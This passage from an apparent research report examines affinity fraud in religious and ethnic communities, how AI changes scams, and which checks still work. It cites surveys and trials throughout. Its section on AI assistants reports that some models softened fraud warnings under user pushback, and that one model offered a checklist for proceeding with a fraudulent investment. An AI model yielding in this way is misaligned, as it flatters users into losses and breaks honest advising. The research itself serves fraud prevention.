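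The last row of the table suggests the opposite. Hoodline's *Study Brands Utah a Senior Scam Hotbed as Rip Offs Soar* (2026) describes a ranking by the privacy company Protect My Data. According to KVNU's *New study finds Utah's reputation as national hub for senior fraud*, the number of victims in Utah rose by a third in a year. Strangers probably commit most cybercrime, so older Utahns may have no special protection from them. Older Utahns may also be more willing to complain to the FBI, which would raise the state's rank even if fraud were no more common there.

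Even so, a community can have few victims of fraud and still lose a lot of money to its own members. Suppose 100 people in one town each lose $500 to strangers, for a total of $50,000. In a closer-knit town of the same size, people ask their neighbors about odd offers, and only 50 lose $500 each. But five residents also each put $87,700, the median investment in Deason and colleagues' sample, into a fellow member's Ponzi scheme. The second town has about half as many victims but loses about nine times as much money.

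In a close-knit town, asking neighbors about an offer protects people from strangers but exposes them to fraud by a fellow member. When a stranger calls with an offer, the neighbors say it sounds wrong, and the person turns it down. When the offer comes from a man they all know, some of the neighbors have already invested, so asking them makes the offer look safer.

Utah's figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because unreported fraud could produce a similar pattern. A commenter on the county analysis suggested that Latter-day Saints might be afraid to report a prominent member, or feel they should forgive him. If so, police records would understate fraud by insiders in the counties where it was most common.

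### The Kenyan broker's clients

Yenkey's study of Nyaga Stockbrokerage in Kenya compares clients of the same firm, so its evidence is closer to the individual victims. Nyaga served about a fifth of the investors on the Nairobi exchange. From late 2006 to early 2008, its agents stole cash and shares from roughly a quarter of its 100,000 clients, according to Chicago Booth. Kenyan research assistants from six tribes worked out the tribe of 94% of the exchange's investors from their surnames.

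The corrupt agents were almost 20% more likely to steal from a client of their own tribe than from an outsider. About a quarter of all clients lost something, so the difference amounts to only a few more victims per hundred clients, and outsiders who chose Nyaga were also at considerable risk.

After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, violence between tribes killed 1,300 people. In the districts where it broke out, members of Nyaga's tribe were about 40% more likely to choose a broker of their own tribe. Those districts were also the riskiest for the firm's clients from that tribe. Yenkey's conference paper, *Tribes and Distrust*, argues that researchers who expect people to be honest within their own group overlook how much opportunity that expectation gives a thief.

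People in a threatened group have good reason to avoid outsiders, which leaves a dishonest member with less competition and less scrutiny. The same could apply to a refugee community whose members have had bad experiences with the state or the majority population, though the Kenyan data don't test this.

Wealth also raised the risk. Rich clients from the agents' own tribe were twice as likely to lose money as poorer ones. WinCapita's victims were richer than average too.

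Nyaga was a licensed business that already held its clients' money, so its agents didn't have to persuade anyone to put money into a fake investment. The study therefore shows whom insiders steal from once they have access, which is only part of what makes a community vulnerable to affinity fraud. But many clients probably chose the firm for its tribal identity without knowing anyone who worked there. An impersonator could exploit this trust, because a firm's apparent identity is much easier to copy than a friendship.

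### Who gets scammed, and who reports it

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. In a Gallup survey of 5,173 American adults in early 2026, six percent said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025 (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*).

| Group | Share who lost money to a scam in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hispanic adults | 9% |
| Black adults | 8% |
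| White adults | 5% |
| No bachelor's degree | 7% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 4% |

The rate didn't vary by age, despite the common belief that scams mainly hurt older people. Other surveys report much higher totals because they use broader definitions. In Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025), 73% of adults had experienced an online scam or attack. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which about three in ten had lost money or personal information to scams.

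The Gallup survey provides little direct evidence about affinity fraud. *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup's full report on the survey, lists scams such as fake rental listings, fake vets and fake job offers. Only 19% of the scams involved an investment opportunity, and the median loss was $500. The higher rates among Hispanic and Black adults could come from income, from the kinds of websites and payment apps people use, or from scammers' choice of targets, none of which requires a fraudster inside the community.

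The survey is more useful for judging official statistics. Only 13% of the scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, and only 20% of those with losses of $2,000 or more did. When the victim reported the scam to nobody, 75% of respondents said one reason was that the victim didn't think reporting would help get the money back, and 58% said the victim didn't know where to go. The FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. People reported losing $12.5 billion that year, about 6% of that upper estimate.

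Communities may report fraud at different rates, which would make comparisons between them less reliable. Most people in the Texas border cities of McAllen and El Paso are Hispanic. According to All About Cookies, McAllen had 686 fraud reports per 100,000 people in 2025 and El Paso had 793, compared with 1,330 in Texas as a whole. If Hispanic adults lose money to scams more often than white adults, as Gallup found, these cities should have more reports per person than the state as a whole. The most likely explanation is that victims there report less.

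But Miami is also mostly Hispanic, and it had 1,669 reports per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates among large American cities. So being Hispanic doesn't itself explain why so few people on the border file reports. Income, age, legal status and how safe people feel contacting a federal agency could all contribute.

### What AI changes

Gallup's respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, though victims often can't tell. *Scam GPT* argues that AI-enhanced scams exploit social vulnerabilities, including precarious employment, according to a summary quoted in *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (Schneier, 2025). The fake scooter company LSSC, which offered high pay for trivial tasks, fits that description.

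Good data on how AI affects particular communities don't exist yet, so the table below combines the cases in earlier sections with reasoning about how each form of fraud works. Each cell compares a community that has the trait with one that doesn't. "Evidence" means at least one documented case or study supports the comparison. Most of this evidence comes from single cases, which show that something can happen but not how often.

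| Trait of the community | Insider scheme | Endorsed scheme | Remote impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public member lists, online worship | Slightly more exposed (inference) | More exposed (inference) | More exposed (evidence: faked clergy) |
| Minority language | More exposed (inference) | More exposed since AI (evidence: LSSC) | More exposed if models write the language well (inference) |
| Reliance on one leader | More exposed if the leader is the fraudster (evidence: INDXcoin) | More exposed (evidence: SEC warnings) | More exposed (evidence: faked clergy) |
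| Distrust or avoidance of officials | More exposed (indirect evidence: Nyaga) | More exposed (inference) | Unclear (inference) |
| Little digital contact | No safer (evidence: the Amish) | Slightly safer (inference) | Much safer (inference) |

AI makes the most difference in the last column and in the row on language, and little difference to insider schemes.

#### Language

Before translation became cheap, a minority language kept many outside fraudsters away, but it also left a community more exposed to its own dishonest members, because warnings from regulators and newspapers mostly came in another language. Deason and colleagues found that states had about 18% fewer Ponzi schemes for each additional thousand journalists, though the result was only weakly significant. If reporters deter these schemes, a community with no newsroom in its language lacks that protection.

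Fraudsters will probably gain more from a language model's translation than the community members they target, at least until regulators send warnings to these communities in their own languages. A member could ask a model to explain an SEC warning to her in Swahili, but only if she knows the warning exists and has a reason to look for it. The fraudster uses translation every day because his income depends on it.

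A language with a few thousand speakers and little written text may protect its community better, for now, than the Swahili and Kinyarwanda that LSSC's operators used. The same applies to religious vocabulary. Latter-day Saints have published sermons, lesson manuals and magazines in English for generations, so a current model can imitate their writing more easily than that of a small church whose customs nobody has written down. Utah may therefore lose some of whatever protection it has from strangers. But Latter-day Saints usually belong to the congregation for their neighborhood, so members can easily check an impersonator's claim to live nearby, though they may not do so.

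#### Online worship

A small church that streams its services gives fraudsters recordings to copy, as a famous online preacher does, but most of its members will see the pastor in person within the week. The people at risk are those who take part only from a distance, such as the housebound, members who have moved away and relatives abroad. A congregation of 300 is much less exposed if ten of its members are distant than if 150 are.

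Immigrant communities often have many distant members because families spread over several countries and keep in touch by phone and chat. When a family friend in the United States recommended LSSC to a woman in Goma, neither could visit the company's offices or meet its managers.

#### Leaders and officials

Reliance on one leader increases exposure to all three forms of fraud, because the leader may be the fraudster, an endorser or the person the fraudster imitates. AI mainly affects imitation. An outsider who wants an endorsement still has to win over a real person. A model could help the outsider prepare, but a pastor is likely to want to meet him in person before recommending an investment to his congregation.

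Distrust of officials has a less predictable effect. It keeps some victims from complaining, which lets a scheme last longer, though LSSC's victims, many of them African migrants, sent complaints from 20 US states. In Kenya, a threatened group turned to its own brokers and was harmed as a result, but the threat came from other tribes rather than the state, so this is only indirect evidence about distrust of officials. People who distrust officials may also distrust strangers who contact them online, which would protect them from impersonators.

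#### Communities with little digital contact

The Amish are the clearest example of a community that AI can barely reach. Most avoid the internet at home, and a cloned voice is of little use against people who rarely take calls from strangers. Yet they lost millions to Monroe Beachy, who was Amish himself. Their risk of fraud by insiders was high before language models existed and will probably stay about the same.

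#### Poorer communities

Language models may also shift fraud toward poorer communities, because automating conversation makes it worthwhile to target people of ordinary means. Each family would lose less money, but the harm could still be serious. In the Gallup survey, 28% of affected households earning less than $80,000 a year reported severe financial hardship as a result.

Existing records would mostly miss such small schemes. A scheme that took $5,000 from each of 100 families would raise $500,000, which is half the minimum that Ponzitracker generally requires and about 3% of the $14.7 million raised by the median scheme that the SEC took to court.

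## Which protective practices still work

A community can change how its members check an offer and who may recommend one more easily than it can change its language or how far apart its members live. AI weakens checks that depend on how a message reads, sounds or looks, but it makes little difference to checks that depend on a person, a public record or a bank account outside the fraudster's control. Some of the best defenses against impostors do nothing to stop a real member of the community, such as a church deacon, from promoting a fake fund.

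### Calling back

A person who receives a request can confirm it by contacting the supposed sender face to face or on a number she already had. She ignores any number in the message, because the fraudster may answer it, perhaps in a cloned voice. This way, she doesn't have to judge whether a voice or video is real. AARP cites a 2025 University of Michigan poll in which only 6% of people aged 50 and over felt very confident that they could spot false information made by AI.

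The National Council on Aging's *Helping Older Adults Fight Scams Through the Power of Community* describes a man named Sherman who got a call that seemed to come from his bank. When he checked with the bank, it told him that nobody there had called and advised him to close his account before anyone could take his money. This is one anecdote, and there seem to be no trials of the method, but it makes sense that checking with the bank directly works, because the scammer doesn't control the bank's own phone line.

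Suppose Ruth receives a message in her pastor's voice urging her to put $20,000 into a fund by Friday. She calls him at the number in the church directory. If a scammer cloned his voice, the two-minute call stops the fraud because he tells her he didn't send the message. He can also warn the rest of the congregation on Sunday.

Now suppose the pastor really sent the message, and the fund is his own Ponzi scheme. Ruth makes the same call, and he confirms everything. She now knows the message came from him, but she is no safer than before. She may even invest more, as Eron's investors did when their checks reassured them.

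Checking with the pastor is only partly effective against a scheme he has endorsed. He will truthfully confirm that he recommends the fund, so Ruth learns something useful only if she also asks whether he has seen any accounts, who holds the money and whether anyone is paying him a commission. An honest pastor may then realize that he hasn't checked anything.

The method also depends on a relationship that predates the message. Sergio reached the real Jennifer LeClaire and still believed the deepfake of her. Members who worship only online could get a leader's number and use it to talk with the leader before anyone asks them for money.

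### Checking the seller with a regulator

In the United States, an investor can look up a seller for free on BrokerCheck, run by the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA. The SEC has similar tools for investment advisers and registered offerings. A fraudster can forge a license certificate in minutes with a language model, but the forgery doesn't change the regulator's records. So this check, unlike reading the seller's own documents, is about as strong as it was before AI.

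Checking licenses and registrations works against some fraudsters inside a community. A search for Ernest Ossei Boateng, the New Jersey promoter, would have turned up no license, and INDXcoin wasn't registered. But Monroe Beachy, the Amish promoter, was a registered representative until 2004, and the Kenyan brokerage Nyaga was licensed too. A license shows only that someone passed an exam and hasn't lost the right to sell.

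A missing registration is harder to interpret than a missing license. The law exempts many private offerings, so an honest community member who raises money from a few friends may not have to register the investment. Someone who finds no registration should ask the seller which exemption applies, then ask the regulator whether that's true.

An impersonator can get around a simple search by using the name of a real, licensed broker. Ruth finds a clean record, but it belongs to someone else. She can catch this by contacting the broker through the details in the regulator's record and asking whether he wrote to her.

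The main weakness is that so few people do this, as Boyd's survey of Eron investors showed.

### Two people for every payment

Many religious groups require two people to handle money together. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints calls this the "companionship principle". Its handbook chapter *Finances and Audits* requires a member of the bishopric (the bishop and his two counselors) and a clerk, or two members of the bishopric, to both take an active part in recording and paying out Church funds. For donations, the Church's *Step by Step* guide requires the two to open each envelope together and compare the money with the donor's form. One may not open envelopes and count while the other does something else.

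Evidence for such controls comes from workplaces. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000. Organizations with anti-fraud controls lost less and caught the fraud sooner. The controls may not explain the whole difference, because organizations that have them are probably better run in other ways. The finding also covers controls in general, not two-person control alone.

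The two-person rule helps against remote impersonation as long as the two people think separately. Suppose a church treasurer gets an urgent request from the "pastor" to wire money to a new account, and any one person has a 20% chance of believing it. If two people judge it independently, the chance that both believe it is 4%. If the second signs because the first already has, the chance is still close to 20%. The guide's requirement that both people watch the same envelope is meant to prevent this. The rule works better still if the second person calls the pastor.

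The rule also stops a treasurer from quietly putting the building fund into a relative's scheme. It doesn't protect members' own savings, where the large losses in affinity fraud occur. Boateng's and Beachy's investors paid them directly.

Investors can apply the same idea to a fund by insisting that someone other than the promoter hold the money, usually a bank or brokerage that sends its own statements. Beachy worked alone, with no outside custodian who could have noticed that his gains were invented. Investors need to find the custodian's contact details themselves, because a fraudster can invent a custodian as easily as an auditor.

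### Leaders who don't endorse investments

The simplest defense against schemes that rely on a respected member's endorsement is for respected members not to endorse any investment. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints comes close to such a rule. Its handbook's *Church Policies and Guidelines* bars members from stating or implying that the Church or its leaders sponsor or endorse their business dealings. The rule is part of a section added in 2021 on affinity fraud, which the Church calls "a shameful betrayal of trust and confidence". Members who commit it may lose their membership and face prosecution.

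Related Church rules forbid some of the methods a promoter would use. Nobody may promote a business in meetinghouses, in classes or on Church social media accounts, and nobody may give a business a list of members. Guest speakers need the bishop's approval and may not solicit customers.

The affinity fraud rule forbids members to say "the bishop is behind this" when they sell an investment, but it doesn't stop a bishop from privately telling a friend that he has invested and is pleased with the returns. A stricter rule would forbid both. A leader could then answer any question about an investment by saying that he isn't allowed to recommend one, and he wouldn't have to judge his friends' businesses, which he is rarely qualified to do.

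A rule that community leaders never recommend investments becomes more valuable as fakes improve. Suppose a church's leaders recommend nine investments for every one that a scammer fakes in their name. A member who sees a video of her pastor praising a fund has to work out whether it is the one in ten. If everyone knows the leaders never recommend investments, she can ignore the video without checking it for odd blinking or bad grammar. Either the video is fake or the pastor is breaking the rule, and she shouldn't invest in either case.

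The rule is much weaker against insiders. It keeps them from using the pulpit and the membership list, but a man's neighbors know he teaches Sunday school whether or not he mentions it. Someone also has to enforce the rule. A bishop answers to a stake president, but Eli Regalado, who created INDXcoin, ran his own church and had no superior who could have told him to stop. In an independent congregation, the elders or the membership would have to hold the pastor to the rule.

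Nobody appears to have measured whether the Latter-day Saint rule has reduced fraud. Such a study would be difficult because the typical scheme takes years to surface and the rule is only about five years old.

### Warnings, and how quickly people forget them

Leaders can also warn their members. In February 2008 the First Presidency, the highest governing body of the Latter-day Saints, issued a letter about fraud schemes and unwise investments to be read in every congregation in the United States and Canada, according to the Church. The First Presidency wrote that it was counseling members "again," so this wasn't its first warning. At a fraud conference a few years later, Church spokesman Michael Otterson cited research that religious Americans are more trusting than average, according to the Church's *Affinity Fraud Called a Destructive Crime at Conference*.

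Utah still had more known Ponzi schemes per person than any other state over the next decade, so the letter didn't end the problem. But it may have helped, since many of those schemes were probably running before anyone read it out, and no one knows how many there would have been without it.

Randomized trials give a better idea of what warnings can do, though none of the published ones seems to have delivered them through a congregation. The most relevant trial, *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce, 2021), randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about the techniques of investment fraud, read the same information, or get neither. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, some adapted from real frauds and some from a real brokerage. Three months later,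 half of those who had a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder.

| Willingness to invest in the fraudulent offers (1 to 10) | Right after the lesson | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.8 |
| Text | 3.03 | 5.6 |
| Video | 3.21 | 5.7 |
| Lesson plus a reminder at three months | Not applicable | 5.2 |

The lesson cut interest in the frauds by about 40% at first. Six months later, people who had seen it only once were as interested as people who had never seen it. Those who got a reminder were still 9.5% less willing to invest than the control group, about a quarter of the original effect. The journal version (2022) concludes that the benefit lasts at least three months, but only with a reminder.

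The reminder did almost nothing for the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, or for the third who knew least about finance. For the low scorers on the cognitive tests, the text alone seems to have backfired. Six months later, they rated their own risk of losing money in the frauds lower than similar people who had read nothing rated theirs.

The study may also overstate how much such lessons would help against affinity fraud. Participants learned to distrust sellers who present themselves as experts and claims that people like them had already invested. Those are good warning signs in a pitch from a stranger, but in a congregation, fellow members really have invested, and you know them personally. A warning for a close-knit group would have to say that the person making the offer may be someone you know and like, and may believe in it.

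A second trial, described in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Scheibe and colleagues, 2014), compared two types of warning among 895 people whom postal inspectors had identified as past fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and warned them about a particular scam, warned them about a different one, or asked what they liked to watch on television. Two or four weeks later, someone called back and tried a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to fall for it. People who had heard about that exact scam were more likely to refuse outright, but their advantage faded with time, while the effect of the other warning didn't. This is mildly encouraging for communities facing AI-assisted fraud, because the details of scams now change quickly and a general habit of caution may outlast them.

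*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to real scams, whereas most fraud education studies ask people what they would do. The study was done with the US Postal Inspection Service and followed 2,253 people who had fallen for mail scams. According to *A fraud awareness mail campaign*, an earlier summary of the trial, some people got a letter telling them that they had paid money to a scam and might be targeted again, others got the letter and five more mailings two weeks apart, and a control group got nothing. Over the next four months, the people who got mail were five percentage points less likely than the control group to respond to another mail scam (p = 0.029), and the mailings cost little more than postage. NAPSA (2025), which represents adult protective services workers, notes that the risk of repeat victimization rises with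 age, so the people who most need such letters are also easy to identify.

#### Learning by helping someone else

Two newer trials tested practice rather than lectures. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, recruited 144 people aged 50 and over through a community center in China. Everyone read the same material on the signs of fraud. One group then chatted with a language model that played a scammer, a second tried to talk a model playing a victim out of falling for a scam, and a third read a scam conversation. A control group read only the material on the signs of fraud.

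The people who helped the pretend victim scored highest on a test of spotting the signs of fraud, beating both the control group and the people who had only read a conversation. Those who chatted with the scammer also beat the control group. The test contained no genuine offers, so higher scores could also mean that people had become suspicious of everything. About a month later the groups no longer differed, but only 84 people came back and three of the four groups had fewer than 20 members, so a modest lasting effect could easily have gone undetected.

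*ShieldUp!* (2025) tested a game that teaches people to recognize scams. Players identified more scams than people who got general awareness material or nothing, and still did 21 days later.

The Chinese result suggests that congregations could inexpensively protect members by having them teach each other about fraud, since explaining a fraud to someone else seems to teach the person who explains it. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults* reports that fraud-prevention professionals also prefer community sessions and trusted messengers to generic campaigns, though this is professional opinion rather than a measured effect.

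The trials suggest that the effect of a single warning fades within months and that a reminder helps. A congregation that meets every week can remind people more easily than a government agency can. Four short warnings a year would match the interval in Burke and colleagues' study. Leaders should also follow up on a warning about a specific scheme, because a warning with no visible consequences can backfire, as the television report on WinCapita did.

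### Utah's register of offenders

In 2015 Utah created the United States' first public register of white-collar criminals. The Utah Legislature (2015) required people convicted of certain financial offenses after December 31, 2005 to register. First-time offenders are exempt if they have obeyed the court's orders and repaid their victims in full. The register shows photographs, names, birthdates and aliases, according to Marketplace's *Utah introduces white-collar crime registry* (2016). The Utah Attorney General expected it to gain about 100 names a year. He argued that people who read reviews before buying a blender often invest their life savings with no due diligence.

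Checking the register can help expose an insider with a criminal past, such as a new member convicted of cheating his last congregation. But the register lists only people who have been convicted, and most of the insiders described in earlier sections had no known conviction for financial crime when they began selling. Jasperson, Dearden and Miller (2021), in *Perceptions of white-collar crime registries*, describe the listed offenses as second-degree felonies. That is a category of state law, so a federal conviction, the usual kind in a large Ponzi case, would probably not put someone on the list.

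Finding no entry on the register is therefore only weak evidence that an offer is legitimate. Suppose an investor thinks an offer has a 20% chance of being a fraud, and 5% of fraudsters are on the register. Finding no entry lowers that chance to about 19%. She may feel much safer than that if she thinks of the search as a background check. A match, however, is an excellent reason to turn down the offer.

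Exempting offenders from the register if they repay their victims is a reasonable compromise. It gives victims a better chance of getting their money back, but it leaves the next community without a warning. Marketplace reports that critics object to the register because it goes on punishing people after their sentences.

Jasperson and colleagues surveyed what people think of the register, but no published study seems to have measured whether it reduces fraud. A study could compare how often convicted fraudsters reoffended in Utah and in neighboring states before and after 2015, although few cases would involve a repeat offender and a reliable answer might take decades. The register is useless against remote impersonation, because the impostor is using someone else's name.

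### Reporting outside the group

A group can discipline a member and still call the police. The Latter-day Saint handbook has a model for this in its rules on abuse, which it defines to include financial harm. Under those rules, members who learn of abuse report it to the civil authorities and also talk to their bishop. The handbook's section on affinity fraud mentions prosecution and loss of membership but doesn't similarly instruct members to report the fraud.

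Reporting a scheme earlier protects people who would have joined later. A complaint that closed the WinCapita Ponzi scheme two months sooner would have spared about a quarter of the investors in Rantala's sample. Any scheme that is still growing when it collapses will have many victims who joined near the end.

In workplace fraud cases, ACFE found that 55% of tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Web forms accounted for 46% of tips and telephone hotlines for 23%. In a congregation, the people best placed to notice fraud are a promoter's bookkeeper, his relatives, and investors whose withdrawals come late. A web form may suit them because nobody sees them fill it in. The grandmother who was too intimidated to stand up against the Amish settlement plan could have objected that way.

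Reporting fraud to outside authorities matters most for the kind AI makes easier, in which one operator runs small schemes in many communities. Each community sees only its own loss and may treat it as a local embarrassment. If they all settle privately, no regulator can notice what the schemes have in common.

Reporting fraud doesn't guarantee a result, as most victims seem to know. It is also risky for a community with reason to fear officials, which may prefer to go through a lawyer or a consumer group it trusts.

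### Asking an AI assistant

The technology that helps fraudsters can also give investors a second opinion. Few of Eron's investors had sought professional advice, but asking a chatbot is free and can be done at any hour without the congregation finding out.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) is the best test so far. Powdthavee gave seven models, all older than today's best, twelve investment scenarios. Three were ordinary investments such as an index fund, three were risky but legal, and six were frauds, such as a scheme promising 40% a year with no ups and downs. In 3,360 conversations, the user asked for an opinion, either neutrally or with obvious enthusiasm, then pushed back over two more rounds. In April 2026, 1,201 American adults played the adviser in the same scenarios.

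None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first answer, but 13% to 14% of the human advisers did. Enthusiastic users got slightly stronger warnings than neutral ones. Pushback against the models' warnings included appeals to authority and claims that other people were investing, which are also the usual arguments for an affinity fraud. The kind of argument made little difference, and models switched to endorsing a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

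Some models weakened their warnings under pressure without reversing their position. After one round of pushback, GPT-4o mini's warnings dropped by an average of 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In one conversation it stopped warning altogether and offered a checklist for going ahead. Powdthavee also instructed models to maximize the user's satisfaction, which softened the warnings but never removed them. A fraudster who builds his own assistant could go much further, so a chatbot that comes with the investment is useless as a check.

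The scenarios were also easier than many real frauds. Models gave weaker warnings when the returns were unlikely rather than impossible. An assistant would almost certainly have objected to the hundredfold returns that INDXcoin's founder allegedly promised. It might not have objected to Beachy's claim that he bought risk-free government securities, because that is a sensible investment and he lied about where the money went. A good assistant would still have advised investors to ask who held the securities, but the advice would have helped only those who followed it.

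False alarms are the other problem. In Powdthavee's study, models endorsed the ordinary investments 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, found something similar with 2,742 real messages, which they labeled as scams, clean or uncertain. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, correctly labeled 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages. Someone asking it about 20 genuine messages would get a wrong or hesitant answer on about eight, and might soon stop asking. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably better.

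Dedicated scam-detection apps may miss scams. The Utah broadcaster KSL tested four with a phishing email, and only one flagged it, according to *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked*.

An AI assistant is most useful against insiders and endorsed schemes, where the other practices are weakest, because it has no personal ties to the people selling or endorsing the offer and can judge it on its terms. It is less useful for working out who sent a message. A well-written request in a deacon's name may contain nothing suspicious, and then the best an assistant can do is tell the reader to call him. Nobody seems to have tested assistants on offers from members of the user's own community, or on offers in languages such as Kinyarwanda, which fraudsters have already used models to write.

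Models can also obstruct the fraudsters who use them. In Squire's simulated furniture scam, the model playing the seller recognized the scam in 472 of the 1,200 conversations, and the buyer kept the money in 339 of those. A fraudster can, however, switch to a model that is less likely to obstruct the scam.

### Does checking damage trust?

Members of close-knit groups lend each other money, watch each other's children and do business on a handshake, which is cheaper and more pleasant than dealing with strangers through contracts. If everyone starts demanding audited accounts, the community may lose more than it would to occasional fraud. Asking a friend for proof can also hurt him, perhaps with good reason.

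The usual reply is that a rule applied to everyone doesn't imply distrust of anyone. Nobody thinks the clerk is a thief because two people count the donations, and the rule protects him from suspicion if money goes missing. Similarly, a pastor who never recommends investments isn't insulting the member who asks for his support, because he would refuse anyone.

Such rules are also much easier for honest people to follow than for fraudsters. Having to use an outside custodian means a fee for an honest fund manager, but it stops a Ponzi promoter from running his scheme. Compliance is therefore a good sign of honesty in Bacharach and Gambetta's sense.

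The reply works less well for checks that individuals make on their own. Ruth's call to her pastor is awkward if she is the only member who ever calls, though a congregation can mostly fix this by announcing that it expects such calls. Rules also stop being impersonal as soon as someone gets an exemption. If the elders waive the custodian requirement for a beloved founder's son, the next person they ask to use a custodian will reasonably feel accused. Rules adopted the month after a family of newcomers arrives will seem aimed at that family, so it is better to adopt them when nobody is selling anything.

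Some evidence suggests that people can learn to be careful without becoming suspicious in general. In Burke and colleagues' trial, the lesson at first made people slightly less willing to invest in the legitimate offer (from 5.14 to 4.51 with the text and 4.80 with the video), a much smaller drop than for the frauds. Six months later there was no significant difference, even among those who got the reminder and remained warier of the frauds. The trial measured trust in investments, and nobody has measured how such lessons affect trust in friends. But a community also loses a great deal of trust when one of its own members takes its savings, so a few routine rules seem worth adopting to avoid that.

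### The practices compared

| Practice | Insider scheme | Endorsed scheme | Remote impersonation with AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming in person or on a known number | No | Only if the investor asks what the endorser has checked | Yes, if the member knows the leader | Individual cases |
| Checking registration with the regulator | Catches unlicensed sellers | Catches unlicensed sellers | Yes, if the investor also contacts the seller through the regulator's details | Individual cases |
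| Two-person control of group funds | Protects the group's money, not members' savings | Protects the group's money, not members' savings | Yes, if the second person checks separately | Workplace data on controls in general |
| Leaders who don't endorse investments | Slightly, by removing the platform | Yes, if leaders keep the rule | Yes, if members know the rule | No evaluation |
| Repeated warnings and practice | Probably weak | Probably weak | Some help | Randomized trials, mostly on fraud by strangers; effects fade within months |
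| Utah's register | Only for people already convicted | Only for people already convicted | No | No evaluation of its effect on fraud |
| Reporting to outside authorities | Shortens the scheme | Shortens the scheme | Lets authorities link cases across groups | Indirect |
| Asking an independent AI assistant | Often, if the promised returns are implausible | Often, if the promised returns are implausible | Can judge the offer but not confirm the sender | Experiments with invented scenarios |
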